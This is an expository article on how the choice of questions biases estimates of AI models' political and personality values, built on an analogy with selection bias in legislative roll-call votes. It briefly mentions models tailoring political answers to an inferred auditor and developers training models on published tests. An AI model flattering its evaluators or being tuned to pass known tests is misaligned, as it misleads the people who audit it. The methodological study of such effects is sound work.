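# How the choice of questions biases estimates of an AI model's values

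## How answers to questions become an estimate of values

Researchers test the values of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking it questions and inferring a disposition from its answers. The disposition might be an economic leaning, an attitude to authority or a readiness to sacrifice one person for several. Psychologists call this a latent trait because nobody observes it directly. Interest in these tests has grown as many people have come to use models to summarise policy debates and answer politically charged questions. But answers depend on the questions as well as on the respondent. Political scientists who estimate legislators' preferences from recorded votes have long worried that their estimates partly reflect which votes took place.

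Studies of political values usually place models left of centre. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes how David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests in 2023, got a left-leaning result on 14, and a year later found most of 24 chatbots left of centre. Rozado got much the same result with newer models in *New results of state of the art LLMs*, though Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out nearer the centre.

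Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement online questionnaire, and documented every step in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In English, the model scored −5.7 on the economic axis and −6.1 on the social axis. Both axes run from −10 to 10, with left and libertarian at the negative ends.

### From a population of questions to a score

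Any such score is meant to represent a population of questions, which is wider than the set the test asks. For a claim about economic views, that population could be every economic issue that divides voters or every economic question that users ask a chatbot, and these are different populations. The Political Compass statements are not a random sample of either. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the statements as a fixed set and warn against interpreting their statistics as if the statements were a sample.

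The next choice is the question set, which is all the items used to produce one estimate. An item is one question or statement together with its allowed answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 14 of the 62 statements are about the economy, 18 about personal social values, 12 about wider society, 7 about the country and the world, 6 about sex and 5 about religion. In the scoring, however, 18 statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. The economic score therefore depends on only 18 answers, and at least four of those are to statements from outside the economic group.

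The next step is the prompt, the text that the model receives. Levy Yeyati and colleagues sent each statement in a separate exchange, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and did not give the model a political identity to play. They also had to pick a language and a temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's output. The model had to answer with a single number for one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It could not choose a neutral option or qualify its answer.

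Coding turns these answers into points. The makers of the Political Compass do not publish their exact formula, so the researchers borrowed weights from an earlier study by Motoki and colleagues. Somebody also has to decide what to do with an unusable answer. Levy Yeyati and colleagues left such answers out, while Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, a study of Swiss politics, filled the gaps with the midpoint of the scale. Under the second rule a refusal counts as a moderate opinion. (Barmettler's main result held under every filler value in the study's checks.)

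Last comes the score itself. The researchers averaged each item's points over four runs, added them up and converted the sums with two more borrowed formulas:

economic score = sum / 8 + 0.38

social score = sum / 19.5 + 2.41

GPT-5.2's economic answers must have summed to about −48.8. The added constants help determine where the centre lies. A respondent whose social points cancel out exactly scores 2.41, on the authoritarian side. "Left of centre" therefore means left of a point that the designers of the scoring chose. Barmettler instead defined the centre as the average position of 184 members of the Swiss National Council who had filled in the same questionnaire as the models. All 66 models clustered to the left of that average, but the parties nearest the cluster were the Green Liberals and the centrist Die Mitte.

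### The main kinds of test

Several political questionnaires are in use, including the Political Compass and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, which sorts Americans into groups from the "progressive left" to "faith and flag" conservatives. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports results from both and calls such tests an "imperfect proxy" for a chatbot's leanings. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored on the left of both the Political Compass and a 25-item Pew battery under a default prompt.

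Voting advice applications are online questionnaires that match a voter's answers to parties' positions. Switzerland's Smartvote has 75 questions, most about a specific proposal, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. In a similar method, researchers ask a model to vote on real parliamentary motions and compare its votes with those of parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses this method and places models on the centre-left in three countries.

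Other tests cover subjects outside party politics. In cross-national value surveys, such as the World Values Survey, people in many countries answer the same questions about family, religion and trust. Researchers give these questions to a model and look for the population whose answers are most like the model's. In moral dilemmas, the model reads about a situation and chooses between courses of action. In pairwise comparisons, the researcher repeatedly shows the model two outcomes, records which one it picks, and fits a ranking to the picks. Most of these tests are multiple-choice, like the Political Compass, and researchers who use them face the same series of decisions.

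### What "values" can mean here

In the behavioural sense, a model's values are a stable pattern in its answers and conduct across situations. Describing that pattern doesn't require any claim about inner belief. Someone who says that GPT-5.2 has left-leaning economic values in this sense is predicting that it will lean left on economic questions outside the 18, and also when it is asked to give advice or make decisions. Whether models have patterns that stable is disputed. Political scientists make similarly limited claims about legislators. Clinton (2012) explains in *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics* that a legislator's estimated position may reflect personal conviction, the wishes of constituents or a mixture, and that the analyst recovers only "the preferences that rationalize the observed votes" under an assumed model of choice.

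The main attraction of the behavioural meaning is that it can be tested. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and asked for a yes or a no, then excluded one model that refused almost every time. The other eight had generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the Smartvote questionnaire, but five of them agreed most with Die Mitte on the referenda. A model's place on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes (a correlation of −0.25, indistinguishable from zero). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the comparison is less clear because the questionnaire offered four answers and the referenda only two. Still, the referenda cover taxes, health care, immigration and energy, which are topics that a score for political values ought to cover.

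In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 26 models label the political slant of 1,063 news articles and found that the models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their labelling errors. This is weaker evidence against the scores, since labelling slant correctly depends partly on skill.

### Unreliable estimates and biased ones

An estimate is unreliable if it varies when the researcher repeats the test, and biased if even the average of a thousand repetitions differs from the true value. More runs reduce only the unreliability. For example, averaging four independent runs instead of using one halves the random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

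A model's average score can misrepresent its individual runs. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, a report in the Russian trade press, describes an informal experiment in which a small lab, Unslop.run, gave the Political Compass to 16 models 30 times each. Fifteen models' scores barely changed between runs. Grok 4.5's average economic score was slightly left of centre, but about half its runs were consistently pro-market and the other half consistently the opposite, so the average described neither group. A score near the centre can also come from a model that hardly responds to the content of the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) notes that when the answer options are shuffled, a small model that picks by position scores near the centre and looks moderate.

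Bias is hard to see because a biased test can give consistent results. Sakhawat and colleagues gave three political questionnaires to seven models with ten differently worded introductions. Differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores, and the introductions for less than 2%. Yet when they compared questionnaires across their models, the social axis of the Political Compass had almost no correlation (0.03) with another test's scale of attitudes to authority, and a strong one (0.72) with its scale of cultural progressivism. Anyone who takes a "libertarian" score on that axis to mean "opposed to authority" makes the same mistake on every run. Changing the introductions could not have revealed this mistake, because the statements that followed stayed the same.

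The agenda effect is the part of an estimate that comes from the researcher's choice of items rather than from the respondent. It recurs every time a fixed question set is used, so it behaves as a bias. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gauged how much a result depends on particular items by drawing a new list at random from the existing items on an axis, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result. They did this 10,000 times. For GPT-5.2, the gap between its French and English economic scores was −1.7 points. The standard deviation of that gap across the four runs was 0.4, whereas redrawing the items gave a 95% interval from −3.1 to −0.5, so the choice of items added more uncertainty than variation between runs. This method still understates the effect of item choice, because the redrawn lists contain only statements that the questionnaire's makers had already chosen.

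### The spatial model of choice

Political scientists use a spatial model of how a respondent's position produces an answer, which helps explain why the choice of items matters so much. The model can represent economic opinion as a line from left to right. Each respondent has an ideal point, the position on the line that they like best, and each item offers two alternatives, which also have positions on the line. The respondent picks the nearer alternative. If the alternatives are at −0.2 and 1.0, everyone to the left of 0.4 picks the first and everyone to the right picks the second. This midpoint between the alternatives is the item's cutpoint. One answer shows which side of the cutpoint a respondent is on, but not how far away they are.

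Real respondents are less tidy, so the usual model adds noise. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, set it out for roll calls, which are legislative votes with a record of each member's choice. Suppose that a respondent's liking for an alternative falls with the square of its distance from their ideal point, plus a random disturbance. The probability of a yes is then

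Pr(yes) = F(b_j x_i − a_j)

Here i labels the respondent and j the item, and x_i is the respondent's ideal point. F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its argument is zero; Clinton and colleagues use the cumulative normal distribution. b_j is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates respondents on either side of the cutpoint. a_j is its difficulty, a term from educational testing, where the same formula relates a pupil's ability to the chance of a right answer.

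The positions of the alternatives, y for "yes" and n for "no", and the amount of noise, s, determine both item numbers: b_j = 2(y − n)/s and a_j = (y² − n²)/s. Discrimination is stronger when the alternatives are farther apart and weaker when there is more noise. It is negative when "yes" is the more left-wing answer. A respondent is equally likely to say yes or no when b_j x_i = a_j, which puts x_i at a_j/b_j = (y + n)/2, again the midpoint.

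Suppose one respondent is at 0.2 and another is at 0.6, and the items have a discrimination of 5, with "yes" as the right-wing answer.

| Cutpoint of the item | Chance of a yes at 0.2 | Chance of a yes at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 84% |
| 1.2 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

On ten items with a cutpoint of 0.4, the first respondent would say yes between one and two times on average, and the second more than eight times. On forty items with a cutpoint of −0.6, both would say yes to almost every item, and a researcher could hardly tell them apart. Apart from noise, the two answer alike on every item whose cutpoint lies outside the interval from 0.2 to 0.6. Noise makes items just outside the interval slightly informative. For example, the respondent at 0.2 is close enough to the cutpoint of the item at 0.0 to say no occasionally. But low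 discrimination makes items inside the interval less informative. With a discrimination of 1, the first respondent would say yes to an item at 0.4 42% of the time, and the second 58%.

*Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, by Poole, Lewis and colleagues, describes software that by default discards roll call votes in which the losing side had less than 2.5%, because near-unanimous votes contain little information about legislators' positions.

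When a questionnaire just adds up points, the score depends on which items were chosen, which is a worse problem than the lost information. The respondent at 0.2 would take the right-wing side nearly every time on forty items with cutpoints at −0.6 and the left-wing side nearly every time on forty items with cutpoints at 1.2, so the same person would come out at opposite ends of the scale. An item response model can correct for this if the analyst knows the items' cutpoints and discriminations, which have to be estimated from many respondents. With one AI model's answers to 62 yes-or-no items, the analyst would have only 62 observations for 125 unknowns (two for each item and one for the AI model). The scale also has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst must supply them. Clinton and colleagues suggest, for instance, fixing Senator Kennedy at −1 and Senator Helms at +1.

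Researchers who study legislatures have many respondents, but they cannot choose the items, because the legislators themselves decide which proposals come to a vote.

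## Why recorded votes are not a fair sample of legislators' preferences

Legislators control what comes to a vote, a problem Peter Van Doren examined in his 1990 article *Can We Learn the Causes of Congressional Decisions from Roll Call Data?* Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues, in *Roll-Call Vote Selection* (2020), could name only eight studies, including Van Doren's, that had examined whether roll calls are a biased sample. All eight concluded that they are.

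A proposal has to pass two filters before it becomes data. First, somebody with power over the agenda has to let it come to a vote. Then the legislature has to record how each member voted, which many legislatures rarely do. Either filter can remove the very items that would have told certain legislators apart. (There are smaller filters too. Members choose when to abstain, and interest groups that rate legislators choose which votes to count.)

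### How agenda control leaves a gap in the cutpoints

Consider a legislature that chooses by majority vote among policies on a single line from left to right. Its median member, M, is at 0. A proposal beats the status quo, the policy that stays in force if nothing passes, whenever M prefers it. Another member, S, is at 0.4 and has some power over the agenda, perhaps as a committee chair or as leader of the majority party. Clinton compares three versions of this situation, building on a game that Romer and Rosenthal published in 1978.

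In the median-voter version, S has no special power. M can propose a change to any status quo, and always proposes 0.

Under negative agenda control, S is a gatekeeper who can block proposals but not write them. If S allows a change, M will move the policy to 0, so S allows one only when 0 is closer than the status quo to S's preferred position, 0.4. S therefore blocks changes to every status quo between 0 and 0.8.

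Under positive agenda control, S (the setter) writes the proposal and M can only accept or reject it. S proposes 0.4 if M would accept it, and otherwise the closest policy to 0.4 that M would accept. If the status quo is between 0 and 0.4, M wants to move it left and S wants to move it right, so nothing happens.

The cutpoint of each vote is the midpoint between the status quo and the proposal, which gives these results:

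| Status quo | Cutpoint, median voter | Cutpoint, gatekeeper | Cutpoint, setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | no vote | no vote |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | no vote | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

With a gatekeeper, status quos below 0 produce cutpoints below 0, and status quos above 0.8 produce cutpoints above 0.4. No status quo produces a cutpoint in between. In general, the gatekeeper blocks every status quo q for which

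X_M ≤ q ≤ 2X_S − X_M

where X_M and X_S are the ideal points of M and S, and the cutpoints that go missing are those between X_M and X_S. A setter leaves the same gap, although fewer status quos are stuck.

Apart from noise, no vote now separates the members between 0 and 0.4. A vote on moving a policy from 0.4 to 0 would separate them at its cutpoint of 0.2, but S wants the policy to stay at 0.4 and won't allow the vote.

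Even without a gatekeeper, no cutpoints fall near the extremes. If status quos run from −1 to 1 and M always proposes 0, every cutpoint falls between −0.5 and 0.5, because it is halfway between the status quo and the proposal. Members at −0.6 and −0.9 therefore vote the same way every time.

### A test on the US House

*Lawmaking and Roll Calls* (Clinton 2007) used the gap to test a well-known theory of Congress, that majority party leaders act as gatekeepers. If they do, the median member of the House and the median member of the majority party should never disagree on a vote that enacts a policy, because the party would have kept a divisive proposal off the floor. Their ideal points, estimated from those votes alone, should therefore be the same.

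Clinton tested this prediction on the successful final-passage votes in each of 17 Congresses from 1967 to 2000, estimating ideal points on a scale where legislators have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two medians ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 and was statistically distinguishable from zero in every Congress. Between 6% and 26% of the cutpoints fell in the interval that should have been empty. Cutpoints are hard to estimate, so Clinton advises caution about them, but the distances alone are enough to reject the prediction. A similar theory about veto players, such as senators who can sustain a filibuster, failed the same test in the Senate.

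The test partly weakens the critique, because the House agenda clearly did not leave the clean gap that the simplest model predicts. It also partly supports the critique, because it exposed a circularity in earlier work. Researchers had used roll calls to measure the distance between pivotal legislators, then used that distance to explain which laws pass. But the theories they were testing imply that the same process determines both which laws pass and which roll calls are held. Clinton argues that this can bias their results by an unknown amount in an unknown direction.

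### Clinton's simulation

Nobody knows legislators' true ideal points, so we can't directly check how far selection distorts the estimates. In the 2012 review, Clinton therefore used an invented legislature. It had 51 members, with 22 spread evenly from −1 to 0 and 29 from 0 to 1, which matched the balance of the parties in the US House at the time. It had 1,000 status quos, spread evenly from −1 to 1.

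Clinton then generated votes under four selection rules. These were the median-voter, gatekeeper and setter rules, and a benchmark with no agenda politics, in which 1,000 votes had cutpoints spread uniformly along the line. Members voted for the alternative they liked better, but each comparison included a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.10 or 0.40. For each of the 12 combinations of rule and error size, Clinton generated 50 sets of votes, ran them through the item response model of Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, and averaged the estimates.

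All 12 sets of estimates correlated with the true ideal points at 0.96 or more, which looks reassuring by the usual standard. The lowest correlation came from the setter rule with the least noise.

The errors were in the spacing between members' estimated positions. With noise of 0.01, the setter rule bunched members between M and S so tightly that they were nearly indistinguishable, and it also produced clumps at the extremes. The gatekeeper rule had a similar effect. With noise of 0.10, the middle clump had largely smoothed out, but the extremes were still bunched. With noise of 0.40, the estimates tracked the true positions closely under every rule, though agenda politics still reduced precision somewhat. The uniform benchmark did well at every noise level, with only a slight distortion at the lowest.

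Clinton's most informative comparison is at the middle noise level, where the estimates correlated with the truth at more than 0.98. With uniform cutpoints, the estimated distance between M and S was 0.64 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.73). With the same legislators but a gatekeeper choosing the votes, the estimate was 0.37 (0.32 to 0.47), about two-fifths smaller.

A correlation can remain high despite an error this large because it summarises the whole range, while the error affects only a small part of it. Suppose legislators are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and an estimate puts everyone between 0 and 0.4 at exactly 0.2 but is perfect for everyone else. The correlation with the truth is still 0.996, yet the estimated distance between a median at 0 and a gatekeeper at 0.4 is zero. The error would not affect someone who only wants to know which members are on the left, but it would badly mislead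 someone who needs that distance to predict how often the legislature will deadlock.

The simulated legislature had nearly 20 votes per member, which is generous compared with about 4 in the real House of 2009–10. The even spread of status quos was also an assumption. Real status quos move as legislatures change policies, and nobody knows where most of them are. In the extreme case where every status quo is at the same point, the proposals do not vary, and the votes cannot be used to measure how members' preferences are distributed.

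### Why noisy voting reduces the distortion

Members make more mistakes when a choice is close, and because of this noise, votes with cutpoints just outside the gap can still separate the members inside it.

Take two members at 0.1 and 0.3, both inside the gap, and a vote on moving a policy from −0.2 to 0. The cutpoint is −0.1, so both should vote yes. But the member at 0.1 is closer to the cutpoint and has less at stake. Under the voting model in the simulation, their chances of voting yes are as follows:

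| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of a yes at 0.1 | Chance of a yes at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 79% | 95% |
| 0.40 | 58% | 66% |

With almost no noise, the two records are identical. With noise of 0.10, the first member would vote no in about 21 of 100 such votes and the second in about 5, a difference large enough to give them different estimated ideal points. With noise of 0.40, this vote separates them less well, but votes with more distant cutpoints start to help. On a vote to move a policy from −0.8 to 0, the first member would vote no about 2.3% of the time and the second about 0.3%. Over hundreds of votes, these small differences add up and make up for the votes the gatekeeper blocked.

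*Theory Driven Bias in Ideal Point Estimates* (Hirsch 2010) used this point against Clinton's 2007 argument. Hirsch added random error to the theories of gatekeepers and veto players and simulated the resulting votes. Pivotal legislators became indistinguishable only when samples were small and votes contained almost no random error, so Hirsch concluded that the bias was unlikely to matter for data from the US Congress. In the later simulation, Clinton used the 0.40 noise level from Hirsch's work and got the same result.

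However, noise helps only if the model of it is right. Analysts can tell members inside the gap apart only by assuming that everyone's errors come from the same distribution and are independent from vote to vote. If one member is more careless than another, or if party leaders pressure some members more than others, this will look like a difference in ideology in the estimates. Analysts also don't know how much noise there is in a real legislature, so they can't be sure there is enough to tell these members apart.

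It probably isn't enough in parliaments with disciplined parties, where members vote with very little error. Ainsley and colleagues point out that such parliaments are common outside the United States.

### Votes that leave no individual record

In March 2018 the Florida Senate approved a ban on AR-15-style rifles by voice vote, in which members call out their votes and nobody records how each one voted. The Senate then reversed the decision in a roll call. A data set of roll calls would contain only the second vote.

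Ainsley and colleagues read the rules of 145 legislative chambers in 105 countries to find out how common unrecorded voting is. For most business, 105 of the chambers normally use a method that leaves no public record of individual votes, such as a voice vote or a show of hands. Only 18 chambers use roll calls for everything. The rest leave some discretion over whether to record a vote.

Some researchers had argued that this is harmless where the rules make it easy to demand a roll call, since members will then demand a large and varied set of them. Ainsley and colleagues checked this in 15 chambers where they could count every vote, recorded or not. On average, only 12% of votes were roll calls. These are some of the figures:

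| Chamber | Who could demand a roll call | Share of votes taken by roll call |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, lower | 30 members | 66.1% |
| Argentina, lower | 10% of those present | 36.3% |
| Australia, lower | 2 members | 30.7% |
| Belgium, lower | 8 members or the speaker | 10.5% |
| European Parliament | 32 members | 7.2% |
| Netherlands, lower | 1 member | 0.5% |
| Barbados, lower | 1 member | 0.1% |

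In the five chambers where a single member could demand a roll call, roll calls averaged less than 1% of votes. In Barbados, the lower house held 3 roll calls in 2,080 votes. Letting one member demand a roll call therefore doesn't guarantee that roll calls make up a large share of votes. The 15 chambers were included because their minutes were detailed enough, so the 12% figure is not a world average.

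Recording only a small share of votes would do no harm if that share were random. There is almost never any record of how members voted on the other votes, so Ainsley and colleagues used a simulation, with assumptions that favoured roll calls. Any member of their legislature could demand one, party leaders had little control over the agenda, and members voted the same way whether or not the vote was recorded. The only strategic element was that parties wanted to look more united than their opponents. If 95% of one party would vote together on a motion and only 70% of the other, a member of the first party demands a roll call. If the two parties would be equally divided, nobody demands one because neither party would gain.

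That is enough to remove the votes that divide moderates, which tend to split both parties. Ainsley and colleagues simulated chambers of 100 members in which about a third of votes were roll calls. Using only the roll calls, a substantial share of the moderates received identical ideal points, and in many chambers more than half of the members did. Using all the votes, no more than three members outside the extremes tied. When they raised the share of roll calls to 64%, 10.3% of members still tied at the median, compared with 2.8% using all the votes.

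Roll-call measures of party unity were also inaccurate. The party that made a proposal looked more united in the roll calls than it was on other votes, and the opposing party looked less united. These errors did not cancel out over a session. On average, a party's unity in the roll calls differed from its unity on unrecorded votes by 8.2 percentage points, and in 39% of chambers the difference was at least 10 points for one of the parties. The difference could go in either direction, so researchers could not remove it by applying a fixed correction.

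The third problem was detecting the number of dimensions. Ainsley and colleagues gave legislators views on two issues and tested whether the usual methods could detect both. With all the votes, the methods missed the second dimension in at most 1 of 25 legislatures. With only the roll calls, about 11% of the total, they missed it in 5 or 10 of the 25, depending on the rule for counting dimensions. About half the motions were on each issue, and both issues still came up in the roll calls, but nobody had wanted to record the votes that would have shown a different ordering of members on the second issue.

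When the researchers increased the number of roll calls but kept their share at around 10%, all three errors stayed about as large as before, as one would expect of a bias.

These simulations assume perfect voting, which Hirsch would regard as the worst case. Ainsley and colleagues therefore repeated them with noise. Small and moderate amounts left the problem in place. Large amounts broke the ties between moderates but made the estimates too imprecise to tell the moderates apart. So noise can restore the lost information only when there are enough votes to average it out. It remains uncertain how often real parties call votes for the motive in the model. Carrubba, Gabel and Hug, in *Legislative Voting Behavior, Seen and Unseen*, model a different motive, in which leaders demand roll calls to keep their own members in line. The selection then depends on party unity, which is one of the main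 things researchers use roll calls to measure.

### What Swiss legislators did off the record

The lower house of the Swiss parliament provides evidence that is missing elsewhere, because for a few years it recorded votes that it did not publish. An electronic system introduced in 1994 recorded every vote, but only certain kinds were published automatically, including final votes on bills and votes on emergency measures. Others became public if 30 members asked. The rest stayed confidential until the rules changed in 2003.

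Hug (2006), in *Selection Effects in Roll Call Votes*, obtained all the votes from 1995 to 2003 on condition of keeping individual members' choices secret. Hug measured each party's unity with the Rice index, which is the gap between its yes and no votes divided by their total. A party that splits evenly scores 0, a party that splits 30 to 10 scores 0.5, and a unanimous party scores 1. These are the averages for the four main parties from 1995 to 1999:

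| Party | Unpublished votes | Automatically published | Published on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicals | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Christian Democrats | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Social Democrats | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| People's Party | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A researcher using only the automatically published votes would have concluded that the Christian Democrats were almost unanimous, while one using only the requested votes would have found them tied for the most divided of the four parties. Neither result matched the party's unity in votes that members expected to stay private. The Social Democrats' unity varied much less across the three kinds of vote, and the People's Party's did not vary significantly, so the size of the bias depended on the party as well as on the selection rule.

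Hug mainly attributes the first pattern to parties having settled their arguments by the final vote on a bill, and the second to members asking for a roll call when a party is divided, perhaps to embarrass it. But the comparison cannot rule out that publicity changed how members voted, since parties may push their members harder on a final vote that everyone will see. *Party pressure in roll call votes*, a later study of the Swiss data, separates the choice of topics from the effect of publicity and finds that members took more left-wing positions when their votes were public. Biased selection of items and changed behaviour under observation can therefore occur together, and a public voting record alone can't show how much each contributes.

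Hug also tried to correct the bias with a standard statistical method that estimates how likely each kind of vote is to be recorded and then adjusts for it. The adjustment moved the unity scores by little more than 0.01, and in about half the cases it moved them further from the true figures, which were available for comparison. Hug attributes this to having little information about why members had asked for a roll call, since the data gave the type of vote but not who had asked for the roll call or much about the vote's content.

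### The case for trusting roll calls

The best-known defence comes from Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who developed the most widely used method of estimating legislators' positions. In their 2007 book *Ideology and Congress*, they called the selection argument "logically correct but empirically irrelevant" for the US Congress. According to Ainsley and colleagues, they reasoned that the congressional record contains enough variety of votes for the estimates to be accurate despite the selection.

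Poole and Rosenthal's earlier paper, *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (1990), gives the claim some support. It analysed every roll call from 1789 to 1985 and found that one main dimension, sometimes with a weaker second one, accounted for most of the structure in the votes. In the modern period, legislators' positions were very stable. Congress's agenda changed a great deal over those years, so if a legislator's estimated position mostly reflected which votes happened to come up, it would probably have shifted sharply as the agenda changed.

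Stable estimates are weaker evidence against a constant bias. If party leaders always keep the same kind of proposal off the floor, the resulting error will be as stable as the legislators' preferences. In Ainsley and colleagues' simulations, a selective record could also make a two-dimensional legislature look one-dimensional, so finding a single main dimension doesn't by itself show that the record is unbiased. Clinton cites evidence of an agenda effect in Congress from a study by Roberts and Smith. When the House began to allow recorded votes in the Committee of the Whole, the form in which it debates amendments, this altered the mix of issues on the record, and legislators' estimated ideal points changed with it.

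Some of the Swiss evidence supports the defence. The published votes gave a distorted picture of party unity, but Hug reports that a map of the political space based on them did not differ significantly from one based on all the votes. Hug attributes this to the Swiss rules, under which at least one vote on every bill was published. Those rules meant that nobody could keep a whole subject out of the data.

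Neither side disputes how selection works. Poole, Rosenthal and Hirsch have good reason to trust the broad left-to-right order of members of Congress, where the voting record is long and varied and members often break from the expected pattern. The critics have shown that estimates of party unity, the number of dimensions and the distances between moderates deserve less confidence, especially in chambers with few recorded votes and disciplined parties.

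## Does the argument carry over to AI models?

Restated for tests of AI models, the critique of roll calls has four steps:

1. The items in a test are not a random sample from a defined population of questions.
2. Whatever gets an item into the test is related to how models answer it.
3. The scoring method cannot recover answers to questions that nobody asked.
4. The score therefore mixes the model's disposition with the test-maker's selection.

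A standard result from survey sampling shows why the second premise matters most. Let a_i be a model's average answer to question i, and p_i the chance that question i gets into a test of fixed length. On average, the test's score will miss the population average by

agenda effect = Cov(p, a) / p̄

where p̄ is the average chance of inclusion. The covariance is zero if inclusion has nothing to do with the answers. Suppose a population has 1,000 economic questions, and a model gives the left-wing answer (−1) to 600 and the right-wing answer (+1) to 400. Its average is −0.2. If the test-maker's habits give the first group an 8% chance of inclusion and the second a 3% chance, a 60-item test will typically contain 48 from the first group and 12 from the second, and the model will score −0.6. With equal chances, the expected score would be −0.2.

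### Are the items a sample of anything?

The first premise holds for the Political Compass. *Navigating the digital spectrum* notes that the test's designers had a Western political context in mind and that the test covers few contemporary issues. But a test can work without random sampling if its questions are interchangeable with the ones left out. Teachers don't pick problems at random for an arithmetic test, yet a pupil who passes one reasonable test will usually pass another.

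Generalizability theory, which splits the error in a score by its source, makes this defence precise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies it to AI systems. Without the terms for judges, which a multiple-choice test doesn't need, its model is

X_si = μ + ν_s + ν_i + ν_si + error

System s's answer to item i, X_si, is the sum of four terms: the overall average μ, the system's general lean ν_s, the amount ν_i by which the item shifts every system's answer, and the system's particular reaction to that item, ν_si. Items are interchangeable if the last two terms nearly average out over any reasonable question set. These terms did not average out for GPT-5.2 on the Political Compass, where redrawing the items changed the gap between languages more than repeating the test did.

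### Does selection follow models' answers?

Test-makers often choose items by how people answer them. For one stage, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* kept the 500 survey items with the largest gaps between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of models' values, kept an item only if people's answers to it correlated at 0.3 or more with the value it was meant to measure. However, a rule based on human answers biases a model's score only if the model's answers follow a related pattern. If they don't, the covariance could be close to zero.

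The connection can also come from a feature of the items that has nothing to do with their subject. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Such tests contain forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things", for neuroticism), and reverse-keyed ones, where it indicates less ("I keep my cool"). Their model of an answer is

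x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait, and k_j is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse one. The response bias b_i is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item's content. After the usual recoding of reverse items, the expected score on a test in which a share r of the items are reverse-keyed is θ_i + (1 − 2r)b_i. On a five-point scale, a model with a neutral trait (θ = 3) and a bias of 0.5 would score 3.5 on forward items alone, 2.5 on reverse items alone, and 3 on a test with equal numbers of each.

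People who agreed more with the forward neuroticism items tended to agree less with the reverse ones, as they should (a correlation of −0.82), but models that agreed more with one set tended to agree more with the other (+0.68). Meyer and Wulff's team attributed 81–90% of the variation between models on the five personality traits to response bias, compared with 9–16% among people. They conclude that anyone can manufacture a profile by choosing the items.

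This is good evidence that selection matters, but it doesn't explain the usual finding that models lean left. The study did not cover politics, and the bias was about half as large in proprietary models as in open ones. The bias also went in both directions, so it spreads models out instead of pushing them all to one side. *Political Bias Audits* codes agreement as right-wing for 36 of the Political Compass statements and left-wing for 20, so a model that tended to agree would move right.

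### Can scoring make up for missing questions?

Poole and Rosenthal's defence of roll calls suggests a reply to the third premise. If one trait governs most answers, a few good items are enough to predict the rest. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from values to well-being. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores, and the next for 12%.

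The component didn't match any trait the questionnaires were designed to measure, even though it looks like the structure the defence requires. It partly reflected how readily a model agreed with statements about having feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable the answers were. A model's score on one questionnaire may therefore help predict its score on another even if neither questionnaire measures the trait it is named after.

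The structure may not extend beyond questionnaires either. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that the value or personality trait an item belonged to explained about half the variance in models' questionnaire answers. When the researchers instead used the probabilities with which models generate text, items for the same trait were no more alike than items grouped at random.

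A model's position on one topic can also differ from its general political lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. A questionnaire that covered only the first three topics would have missed its conservative position on policing.

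So the conclusion that scores mix the model's disposition with the selection of questions is sound, but we can't tell how large the effect is from the argument or from a single question set. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their comparison of languages, where their main design cannot separate the model's behaviour from differences between the translated questionnaires.

### How testing a model differs from watching a legislature

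In a legislature, the gatekeeper blocks votes because of where members stand, so the missing cutpoints fall between the members whose positions matter most. With an AI model, the evaluator chooses the questions, so there is no general reason for the gap in a questionnaire to fall near the model's position. The evaluator is more like an interest group that rates legislators on votes it selects. Clinton cites work showing that such ratings make legislators look more extreme than they are. But the model and its developer also have some influence, because the model can refuse questions and the developer can train it on published tests.

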